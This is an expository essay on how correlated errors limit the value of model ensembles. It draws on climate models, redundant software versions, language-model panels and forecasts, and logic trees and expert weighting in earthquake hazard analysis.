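Strong correlations are common in practice. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) describes a set of up to 58 infectious disease forecasting models in which one cluster of 14 had an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 are equivalent to about 1.15 independent models. The paper also considers 28 unbiased models that are each only 5% better than a simple baseline. If their errors were uncorrelated, their average would have an error about 82% below the baseline's. Most of the models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble beat the baseline by more than 5%, but the ensemble's error was only 39% below the baseline's.

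### Family resemblances among climate models

*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) drew a family tree of climate models from their output alone. It compared how surface temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in each model's control simulation, a run without rising greenhouse gases, and grouped the most similar models. Models from the same institution were close together, as were successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmospheric component. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in the next generation were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some had also exchanged ideas and code with other models. The new generation matched observations better, but its agreement with the old one was not an independent check.

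Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models the 24 models in CMIP3 were equivalent to. For each model they mapped the errors in 35 climate quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, averaged over 1979–1999. Maps from different models resembled each other, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, and the effective number was between three and four. Pennell and Reichler then removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models. The effective number rose only to 7.5 by one method and 9 by another.

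The paper's main result is the higher pair of figures, but the lower pair is more relevant to the accuracy of the ensemble average, because the adjustment behind the higher pair removes the shared error that averaging can't reduce. Even the lower pair may be too high, because the method uses the squares of the correlations. For 24 models with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, it gives an effective number of 3.6, compared with 1.9 from the formula above.

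Obviously related models account for little of the lack of independence. When Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that had close counterparts from the same centre or with shared code, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%.

Climate scientists do not agree on what makes two models dependent. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, review three definitions:

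- **Ancestry:** models are dependent if they share code or components. Analysts could establish this before running anything, but developers rarely publish full histories, and version numbers are an unreliable guide.
- **Distance between outputs:** models are dependent if their results are similar. This is easy to calculate, but different mechanisms can produce similar results, and models that are all close to the truth are also close to each other.
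- **Correlation between errors:** models are dependent if they depart from the observations in the same way. This avoids penalising models for being right together, but the answer depends on which observations the analyst uses.

Models should agree where observations have settled a question, so sharing the well-established equations for the motion of air is not a harmful kind of dependence. Sharing the same approximation for clouds may be harmful, because the evidence is consistent with several.

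The correlation between models' errors should also be compared with the value expected for independent models. Under the exchangeable reading, which treats the real climate like one more model, chance variation in the real climate contributes to every model's error. The errors of two independent models then have a correlation of 0.5, so the effective number of models can't exceed 2 even if they share no assumptions. Chance matters much less for long-term averages, and Abramowitz and colleagues suggest that the errors of independent models should then be uncorrelated. Pennell and Reichler used averages over about 20 years, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the correlation they found.

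### Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Engineers tested the assumption of independence directly in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th, more thoroughly tested version.

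The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On 704 inputs at least three failed, when fewer than one such input would be expected under independence. Students who had never discussed the work made similar mistakes. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

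The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students blamed careless programming and inadequate testing. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiment had counted faults but not tested whether failures coincided. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults in unrelated parts of their code. Knight and Leveson also noted that a group led by NASA, which included one of their critics, had since run 20 other programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

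Voting still reduced failures. According to the reply, the programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and majority votes among three of them failed on 0.004%, about one-seventeenth as often. But if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the votes would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone, an idea that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put into mathematical form in 1985. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of them, but they actually fail together on 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. The extra joint failures come from the variation in difficulty,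 even though the programmers did not copy each other and the programs fail independently on any given hard input. In general, the probability that two such programs fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs.

The cost of writing several versions of a program long limited the use of N-version programming. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to experiment with the method again. How much they gain will depend on whether language models make different mistakes.

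### Correlated errors among language models

Language models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when the companies were different. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question count as sharing a mistake.

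Polling several models may therefore add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper presents as a sign that the group collectively knows the answers. This is weak evidence, since 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

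*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones, and a larger panel with the same average correlation would be worth at most about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. A simulated panel whose members had the same individual error patterns but voted independently was right about 94% of the time. When all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was right 91% of the time.

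Eckhardt and Lee's explanation accounts for little of this gap. Kohli sorted the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, and this measure of difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% with finer categories. Items that are easy for people may still be hard for language models in general, and human disagreement wouldn't measure that.

The evidence about forecasting is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. But each model's error is calculated by subtracting the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two people forecast tosses of a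 fair coin by independently picking random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared mistake. An equal-weight average of their forecasts would be about 11 points too high, however closely they agreed.

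In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked four versions of Claude and two of the Chinese model Qwen 3,000 prediction-market questions, without letting them look anything up. The correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 for questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.62 for those settled after June 2025. They report that the rise was concentrated among the Claude models, which gave similar, cautious forecasts once they could no longer rely on memory. The models were scored against the same outcomes, which also affects this correlation, and three of the Claude models had training data from the later period. But if the pattern holds more widely, models' errors are most alike on questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

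*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids the problem of the shared outcome by counting right and wrong answers. In simulated markets with ten language-model traders, the traders were all right or all wrong much more often than independent traders with the same error rate would be. None of these forecasting studies covers the newest models, but Kim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and correlation that gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

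### When agreement counts as evidence

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether agreement between simplified models is evidence. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that if several models make different simplifications and all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any particular simplification. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if all the models are false, they may agree because they share a false assumption. Their agreement would guarantee a true result if scientists knew that one of the models was true.

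Levins replied that the models should share a plausible core and differ in their other assumptions. If the result follows from the core combined with every reasonable version of those other assumptions, it depends on the core alone. Agreement then shows which assumption the result depends on, but scientists still need separate evidence for that assumption. For example, climate models all produce warming when carbon dioxide rises because they all include its absorption of infrared radiation, which laboratory measurements confirm. If the models gave the same future rainfall for a region only because they shared an approximation for clouds, that result would lack comparable support.

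A Bayes factor makes the disagreement more precise. For a result on which the models agree, it is

p(models agree on it | it is true) / p(models agree on it | it is false).

Agreement among models is strong evidence for a result only if the models would probably have disagreed had the result been false. Suppose a result has a prior probability of 50%, and the models would agree on it with probability 0.9 if it were true. If they would also agree with probability 0.6 if it were false, because they share a simplification, the ratio of these two probabilities is 1.5 and agreement raises the probability of the result to 60%. If they would agree on a false result with a probability of only 0.05, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to 95%. The number of models affects the strength of the evidence only by changing the probabilities of agreement on a true result and on a false one.

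The philosopher Wendy Parker applied this reasoning to climate models in 2011. A prediction on which the models agree is likely to be true if the ensemble probably contains at least one model good enough for that prediction. Agreement substantially raises confidence in a prediction if the models are much less likely to agree on a false prediction than on a true one. Parker concluded that nobody had established either condition for the interesting predictions of the models then in use. Those predictions may still be true, but they need support from evidence other than the agreement.

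Jonah Schupbach argued in 2018 that a new model or experiment adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. One of his examples is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water. Robert Brown first saw it in particles from pollen, so one explanation was that the particles were alive. More pollen could not have ruled this out, but powdered glass and rock did, because they jittered too. By the same reasoning, a climate model from another institution can help rule out a coding error as the source of agreement, but not an approximation for clouds that both institutions use.

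### Repairs and their limits

Reweighting the models can't remove an error that all of them share. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, every weighted average is too high by that amount, because the weights sum to one. Reweighting helps only with errors that only some models have.

For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one model from each institution, or more if its models are clearly different, and removing near-copies held elsewhere. This misses subtler similarities between models from different institutions, which Pennell and Reichler's results suggest are the larger part of the problem. Weighting models by how much their outputs differ, as in the US climate assessment, can detect some of these similarities but may penalise models for converging on the truth. Abramowitz and colleagues also cite a study by Herger and colleagues in which the average of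 a subset chosen for accuracy alone could be less accurate than the average of a random subset.

An analyst can test language models on questions with known answers to find which models' errors tend to coincide, then discount agreement among those models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes such a filter and uses a small set of trusted answers to decide when to apply it instead of a simple majority vote. These methods may recover little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli tried two established ways of weighting votes, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between a panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

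Adding a differently built source can improve a forecast more than adding another similar model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined forecasts from a language-model system with prediction-market prices. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On a second set of questions, the system was more accurate than the market, and adding the price made its forecasts worse. A new source has to be reasonably accurate as well as different. In *TimeSeek* (2026), language models' errors had correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 with markets' errors, and the model with the lowest correlation made poor forecasts on the most uncertain questions.

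Engineers can also try to make the errors differ by design. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if two teams use methods that tend to lead to failures on different inputs, their programs can fail together even less often than they would if they failed independently. To plan this, engineers have to know in advance which inputs are likely to cause failures under each method.

Testing whether any of these repairs has worked is impractical when failures are very rare. Knight and Leveson could count coincident failures because they had a million inputs with known answers. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. If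 two systems each fail once in a million uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a trillion uses. Even if they failed together ten thousand times as often, seeing one joint failure would take about a hundred million uses on average.

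## Logic trees in earthquake hazard analysis

Designers of a nuclear plant need to know how hard the ground might shake about once in 10,000 years, but the earthquake catalogue that forecasters use for California starts in 1850. Earthquake engineers therefore build the estimate from parts. They list alternative models for each part, weight each model, and combine them in a logic tree.

### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

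A hazard curve shows the yearly frequency with which shaking at a site exceeds each level. Engineers often measure shaking by the peak acceleration of the ground, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The curve comes from two models. A source model lists the earthquakes that could affect the site, with their magnitudes, locations and yearly rates. A ground-motion model gives the probability distribution of the shaking that each earthquake would cause at the site. The yearly frequency of shaking above level a is

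λ(a) = Σ_i ν_i P(shaking > a | earthquake i),

where ν_i is the yearly rate of earthquake i.

Suppose a large earthquake on a distant fault happens once in 100 years and typically shakes the site at 0.1 g, while smaller local earthquakes happen once in ten years and typically produce 0.05 g. Actual shaking varies around these medians, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6. Shaking then exceeds 0.25 g in 6.3% of the large earthquakes and 0.37% of the small ones, so the yearly frequency is

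0.01 × 0.063 + 0.1 × 0.0037 = 0.0010,

or once in 1,000 years. The same calculation for 0.5 g gives about 4 in 100,000, or once in 23,000 years. Repeating it for every level produces the whole curve.

The variation around each median is aleatory, and a single hazard curve already includes it. Uncertainty about the medians or the earthquake rates is epistemic, and each alternative produces a different curve. The curves differ most for rare, strong shaking. In *Fast Propagation of Epistemic Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard via Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Houng, Ceferino and Abrahamson consider three ground-motion models with medians of about 0.075, 0.1 and 0.135 g. Shaking above 0.25 g is about seven times as likely under the model with the highest median as under the one with the lowest. Shaking above 0.45 g is 17 times as likely.

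### A tree with four end branches

Kulkarni and colleagues introduced logic trees to earthquake hazard analysis in 1984. Each node represents one uncertain part of the calculation, and each branch from it is an alternative model or value with a weight. Each path through the tree consists of one branch from every node and gives a complete hazard curve, whose weight is the product of the branch weights along the path.

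For example, a logic tree might have two source models, A and B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and two ground-motion models, 1 and 2, with the same weights. The table shows the yearly frequency that each of the four end branches gives for one level of shaking.

| Source model | Ground-motion model | Weight | Frequency per 100,000 years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
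| A | 2 | 0.24 | 10 | 2.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 |
| B | 2 | 0.16 | 100 | 16.00 |

The mean frequency is about 19 per 100,000 years, and the last branch accounts for 83% of it. The weighted median is 2, because the two lowest branches together have 60% of the weight. Halving the last branch's weight and scaling up the others would lower the mean to about 12 and leave the median unchanged. Analysts usually report the mean curve along with several percentiles, and they disagree about which of them should guide decisions.

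Multiplying the weights assumes that the choices at different nodes are independent. If source model B and ground-motion model 2 tend to be right together, their shared branch should have a higher weight, say 0.28. The mean then rises to about 30, even if each of the four models keeps its overall weight.

Some nodes represent a continuous quantity, such as the largest magnitude a fault can produce, and analysts approximate its distribution with three to five values. Where they place those values matters as much as the weights. Houng and colleagues compared two approximations to a normal distribution, both with weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. One puts the outer values 1.65 standard deviations from the centre, which reproduces the variance of the distribution. The other, which the 2023 US national hazard model used, puts them one standard deviation away and captures only 37% of the variance.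 In a test with three uncertain quantities, the two approximations gave mean frequencies of shaking above 0.5 g that differed by a factor of about 1.8. Adding values quickly makes the tree unmanageable. Ten nodes with five values each give almost 10 million end branches, and the 2023 US model for Hawaii has about 2.9 trillion.

### What the weights are supposed to be

If the weights are probabilities, the mean follows from the law of total probability only if exactly one end branch is right, which is again the M-closed case. The branches must be mutually exclusive (no two can both be right) and collectively exhaustive (the right one is on the tree). Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, warned that real trees may not meet either requirement.

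Published ground-motion models are neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive. Researchers fit them to overlapping sets of recordings, so two branches of a logic tree may contain nearly the same model. And no published equation is likely to be exactly right for a particular site.

Some analysts have tried to keep treating the weights as probabilities by replacing the claim that a model is true with a weaker one. Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn treated a weight as the probability that a model is the one that should be used. Roger Musson proposed in 2012 that it is the probability that a model is the best one available. Douglas recounts Julian Bommer's reply to Musson in *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models*. If a region has only one published model, that model is certainly the best available and gets a weight of one, which implies no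 uncertainty. But a region usually has only one model because there are few data, so the uncertainty may be very large. The objection is sound, because the best available model can still be inaccurate.

Bommer and Scherbaum also questioned how analysts average the curves. Suppose two equally weighted curves reach a frequency of once in 10,000 years at 0.2 g and 0.6 g. Averaging these two levels of shaking gives 0.4 g. An analyst could instead average the frequencies at each level of shaking, then find the level at which the average is once in 10,000 years. If doubling the shaking cuts the frequency to a quarter on both curves, this second method gives 0.45 g. Bommer and Scherbaum suggested that averaging the shaking may be more rational, given how engineers use the results in design.

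### Treating the branches as a sample

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, argue that analysts doing probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) should give up the idea that one branch of the logic tree is true. In their example, a boy named Tim has two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads comes up 54% of the time in the long run. But a hazard analysis is like tossing the same unknown coin every time, so the long-run frequency is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. Similarly, the mean of a logic tree is not the frequency with which strong shaking will occur.

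Supporters of the mean, including Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro in 2005, treat it as the hazard itself. In the coin example, they are right about a single toss, because someone betting on it should put the chance of heads at 54% however the coin was chosen. But over repeated tosses, the choice of coin matters. The probability of ten heads in a row is about 0.2% if someone picks a new coin each time, and 2.7% if one unknown coin is used throughout. The mean alone therefore understates the chance of a long run of bad outcomes.

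Marzocchi and colleagues propose treating the branches as a sample from a wider distribution of possible frequencies and estimating that distribution. They often use a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, with the same mean and variance as the branches. The estimated distribution can include values that no branch gives. With 15 branches, they calculate a 13% chance that the true value lies outside the branches' range.

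The result depends on the type of distribution, especially when there are few branches. A Beta distribution matched to the four branches in the table puts about 4% of its probability above the highest branch and about a third below the lowest. That third comes from the shape of the Beta distribution and has no support in the four models. The method also requires the branches to be an unbiased sample, which published models may not be, and the weights to allow for similarities between models.

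A logic tree with thousands of branches still requires judgement. For the Californian city of Redding, 7,200 results from a state-wide forecast fell into two groups with a gap between them. Marzocchi and colleagues say that analysts who consider the models representative should keep the two-peaked distribution, while those who think the models cover only two extremes could use a Beta distribution that fills the gap.

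### Scaling one model up and down

Most analysts fill the ground-motion part of the tree with published models. Like the climate archive, this is an ensemble of opportunity, and its spread may be too small. In California, for example, five research groups developed models from the same database and consulted each other extensively. The US Geological Survey (USGS) judged the five too similar, so it added a higher and a lower version of each. The scaling factor is

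exp[0.4 √(n/N)],

where N is the number of earthquakes behind the model in a given range of magnitude and distance, and n is the number of magnitude 7 or above within 10 km, usually the range with the fewest. In that range, the factor is exp(0.4), or about 1.5. With four times as many earthquakes, it falls to 1.2. Douglas considers the scaling reasonable but objects that the starting figure of 50% seems arbitrary. A model with one large nearby earthquake behind it gets the same factor as a model with hundreds.

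In the backbone method, the analyst chooses one or a few central models and scales them up and down to create other branches that cover the uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for assessing the epistemic uncertainty captured in ground-motion models*, built a backbone model to check their main analysis for Sizewell C, a new nuclear plant in England. They made nine versions of a model for western North America by combining three values for the stress that an earthquake releases with three for how strongly the local rock absorbs rapid vibrations.

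With this method, the analyst sets the width of the uncertainty explicitly, so it no longer depends on what researchers happened to publish. Douglas also regards the branches as mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. They are exclusive because a scaling factor has only one correct value, but they are exhaustive only if the central model has the right form, since every branch shares that form. For example, constant scaling can't correct a central model that misrepresents how shaking weakens with distance. The method thus replaces much of the structural uncertainty with parameter uncertainty, which is easier to handle but may leave out the error that matters.

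A different weakness of a tree of published models is pinching, in which most or all of the models give nearly the same prediction for some combination of magnitude, distance and type of shaking. Pinching is most worrying where there are few data. The five Californian models, for instance, tend to agree more closely as magnitude increases, even though the recordings become sparser. In the Challenger analysis, the regressions diverged outside the range of the data, so the analyst could at least see that the extrapolation was uncertain. Pinched models don't reveal this uncertainty, and their agreement may only mean that the developers extrapolated from the same few recordings in similar ways.

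Reviewers of the Sizewell C study asked whether its five published models were pinched, meaning that their predictions were too close together at some magnitudes and distances. Aldama-Bustos and colleagues plotted the spread of predictions across many magnitudes and distances and compared it with the spread in other studies and in the backbone model. They found some narrow bands, such as one for moderately rapid shaking in magnitude 5 earthquakes, but judged that none was narrow enough to reject the model. Most of the other models they examined had similar bands. They suggested that the bands may reflect a larger number of good recordings, in which case the agreement is justified and a backbone model with constant scaling would overstate the uncertainty.

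### California's earthquake forecast

The third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, or UCERF3, estimates how often earthquakes of each size occur throughout the state. Powers, Shome and Petersen (2017), in *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard*, describe its logic tree:

| Uncertain part | Alternatives | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the faults | 2 | 0.5 each |
| Rate at which each fault slips | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
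| Magnitude for a given size of rupture | 5 | 0.2 each |
| Distribution of slip along a rupture | 2 | 0.5 each |
| Yearly earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above | 6.5, 7.9 or 9.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Largest magnitude away from known faults | 7.3, 7.6 or 7.9 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Map of earthquakes away from known faults | 2 | 0.5 each |

Multiplying the numbers of alternatives gives 1,440 end branches. The five ground-motion models, each in its original, higher and lower versions, raise the total to 21,600.

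Powers and colleagues calculated a hazard curve for every end branch and measured how far each choice moved the result. In downtown Los Angeles, the most influential choice was between the original, higher and lower versions of the ground-motion models, which split the results into three clusters. Much of the apparent uncertainty there therefore comes from the USGS's assumption of 50% rather than from disagreement between published models. Across 40 sites, ground motion and fault slip rates mattered most, and the maximum magnitude assumed for earthquakes away from known faults had little effect.

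The important choices also depend on what the analyst wants to estimate. The Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) describes a project on expected yearly losses in which only four of nine choices mattered much. These included the ground-motion model and the yearly number of magnitude 5 earthquakes, but not the fault slip rates. In *Trimming the UCERF3-TD logic tree*, Porter, Milner and Field (2024) studied building losses across California using a version of the forecast in which earthquake probabilities change over time. They cut its 172,800 combinations to as few as 15 while preserving the distribution of losses.

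A logic tree with many branches can still omit serious possibilities. The 1,440 branches in *Uniform California earthquake rupture forecast, version 3 (UCERF3)* are combinations of only 21 alternatives. Field, Biasi and colleagues (2013) acknowledge there that the range of models is limited, partly because they constrained the models to stay close to the previous forecast.

### How much uncertainty different studies capture

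Analysts cannot observe whether a logic tree captures enough uncertainty, so they compare it with other trees. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) examined 30 studies of individual sites, almost all nuclear. For a given yearly frequency, it measured the standard deviation of the logarithm of shaking across each study's hazard curves. Most values were between 0.3 and 0.6, so the 84th percentile of shaking was about 1.8 to 3.3 times the 16th.

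A few studies were far outside this range. For shaking expected once in 10,000 years, a 1994 analysis of the Vogtle plant in the United States had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on two measures of shaking, which makes the 84th percentile about 11 times the 16th. A study of the Krško plant in Slovenia had a standard deviation of about 0.1 for peak acceleration, which implies a ratio of only 1.2.

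As expected, uncertainty was generally higher in geologically stable regions, where there are fewer strong earthquakes to learn from. But it was about the same for shaking expected once in 475 years as for shaking expected once in 100,000 years, even though the rarer shaking is much further from anything on record. Uncertainty usually fell when a site was studied again, as one would expect when knowledge accumulates. An exception was Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, where the standard deviation on one measure rose from about 0.2 in a preliminary study to 0.5 in a more thorough one. The early estimate was probably narrow because the analysts had not considered some alternatives.

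Studies can disagree about the uncertainty at the same place. Douglas compared a Europe-wide hazard model with a detailed study of the Mühleberg nuclear plant in Switzerland. Attributing all the uncertainty to the ground-motion model, he calculated standard deviations of 0.18 for the first and 0.41 for the second. He uses an approximation in which the mean level of shaking exceeds the median by a factor of

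exp(kσ²/2),

where σ is this standard deviation and k measures how steeply the hazard curve falls. With k at about 2, the mean is 3% above the median in the European model and 20% above it in the Swiss study. Making a tree wider thus raises the mean even if its centre stays the same.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest using the usual range as a check, since a study far outside it may need an explanation. They also warn of anchoring, where analysts adjust a new tree to look like earlier ones. Studies would then agree more closely without any new evidence that the usual range is right.

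### Testing the forecasts against later shaking

Records from a single site are almost useless for testing forecasts of rare shaking. In the four-branch tree, fifty years without shaking above the chosen level would favour the branch with the lowest forecast rate over the branch with the highest by a factor of only 1.05.

Researchers can gain more information by combining sites. If a forecast gives each of 1,000 sites a 2% chance of shaking above some level in 50 years, it predicts that 20 sites will exceed that level, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 if the sites are independent. But one large earthquake can shake many sites at once, so the number will vary much more, and the 1,000 sites may provide no more information than a few dozen independent ones.

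Marzocchi and colleagues add that testing only the mean can lead researchers to reject a reliable forecast. Suppose the mean probability is 2% at every site, but the logic tree gives a range of 1% to 5% because of uncertainty about ground motion that affects all sites. If the true probability is 4%, about 40 of 1,000 sites will exceed the level. That result contradicts a forecast of exactly 2% but is within the tree's range, so a fair test has to use the whole distribution. A wide distribution is harder to contradict, so passing the test is weaker evidence for the forecast.

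Smaller, more frequent earthquakes can test parts of a forecast. One of UCERF3's two methods for mapping earthquakes away from known faults had performed well in tests on magnitudes of about 4 to 5. The working group still gave it only half the weight, because it was unclear which method would be better for magnitudes above 6. Comparison with the historical record also showed that the previous forecast predicted too many earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7. According to Powers and colleagues, this was partly because the model included too few ruptures that spread across several faults, and UCERF3 added more.

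Ground-motion models are harder to test where strong earthquakes are rare. For Sizewell C, Aldama-Bustos and colleagues collected recordings from Britain and nearby parts of Europe, but most were of earthquakes below magnitude 5.3 and more than 100 km away. They used the recordings only as a rough guide when choosing models, and they set the weights by judgement.

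## How experts assign weights to competing models

Weights set by judgement, like those for Sizewell C, depend on which experts the analysts ask, what the experts have read, and how their answers are combined. Two studies of the same American nuclear plants in the late 1980s showed that these factors can have large effects.

### The Livermore and EPRI studies

The US Geological Survey advised that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then estimated the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, did the same for most of those sites. Livermore questioned its experts individually and combined their answers. EPRI put its geoscientists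 into teams, and its analysts chose three ground-motion models after a workshop.

Both studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher. According to the National Research Council, the mean yearly frequencies of strong shaking differed by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer, generally within a factor of two for shaking of 0.2 g.

One high estimate can pull the mean far above the median. Suppose four experts put the yearly frequency of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 20.8 in 100,000, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts had this kind of influence. The US Department of Energy (1992) noted that this expert's input could dominate the upper percentiles of the results, and analysts began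 to quote Livermore's figures with and without it. The department also saw a risk that EPRI had understated the uncertainty about ground motion.

Livermore's first explanation for the gap between the two studies' hazard estimates was technical choices, such as the smallest earthquake to count and whether to correct for local soil. That didn't explain why competent people with similar data had chosen so differently. Researchers at the laboratory later concluded that the gap came from how the analysts had questioned the experts. A new elicitation reduced it from orders of magnitude to small factors. This showed that a change in questioning can alter a hazard estimate by a factor of ten or more, though the closer agreement didn't prove either study right.

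### The SSHAC procedure

In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that differences between hazard studies came more from procedure than from technical matters.

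In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), the analyst's goal is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would hold if they carried out the study. The specialists need not agree on one correct model. The center is the middle of the distribution of interpretations, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range extends to the least likely interpretations that still have technical support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later guidance refers instead to technically defensible interpretations, which puts less emphasis on how many specialists hold a view.

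Under the original definition, a panel is a sample of a larger community, so an outlier's weight should depend on how common that view is in the community. In the example above, the fifth expert has 20% of the weight. If only one specialist in fifty shares that expert's view, a representative mean would be about 3 in 100,000 instead of 20.8. Weighting views this way makes it harder for one person to dominate the result, but it also gives less weight to an unpopular view that happens to be right.

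The procedure has four levels. The project leader can choose a different level for each question, depending on how important and contentious the question is and how much time and money are available.

| Level | Who assigns the weights | How they gather evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator | Reads the literature and draws on experience |
| 2 | A technical integrator | Also contacts the specialists behind competing models |
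| 3 | A technical integrator | Also brings those specialists together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of experts, led by a facilitator | Hears the debate, then each expert weights the models |

For example, engineers assessing a large bridge in Illinois might use Level 3 for the disputed evidence of large prehistoric earthquakes nearby and Level 1 for everything else.

The committee separated several roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A proponent argues for a particular model. A resource expert, such as a geologist who has mapped the nearby faults, knows a particular data set or method. An evaluator weighs all the models, including any of their own. An integrator combines the evaluations and takes responsibility for the result. One person can play different roles at different times but must say which one applies.

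At Level 4, the experts first study a common set of data and meet in workshops, where proponents defend their models and the evaluators question them. The facilitator tries to find out whether a disagreement comes from the data, the theory or a misunderstanding. To do this, the facilitator may ask listeners to explain an argument back to the person who made it, whether or not they agree with it. The facilitator then interviews the evaluators individually. Each evaluator gives their own weights, then estimates the distribution that the wider community would give. The evaluators see what their answers imply for the hazard and can revise those answers before the facilitator combines them.

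The facilitator usually aims to give the evaluators equal weight. Budnitz and colleagues consider this appropriate only if the evaluators are equally credible, depend on one another's information to the same degree, and form an unbiased sample of the community. The facilitator may reduce the weight of an evaluator who insists on a single model, because that person is acting as a proponent.

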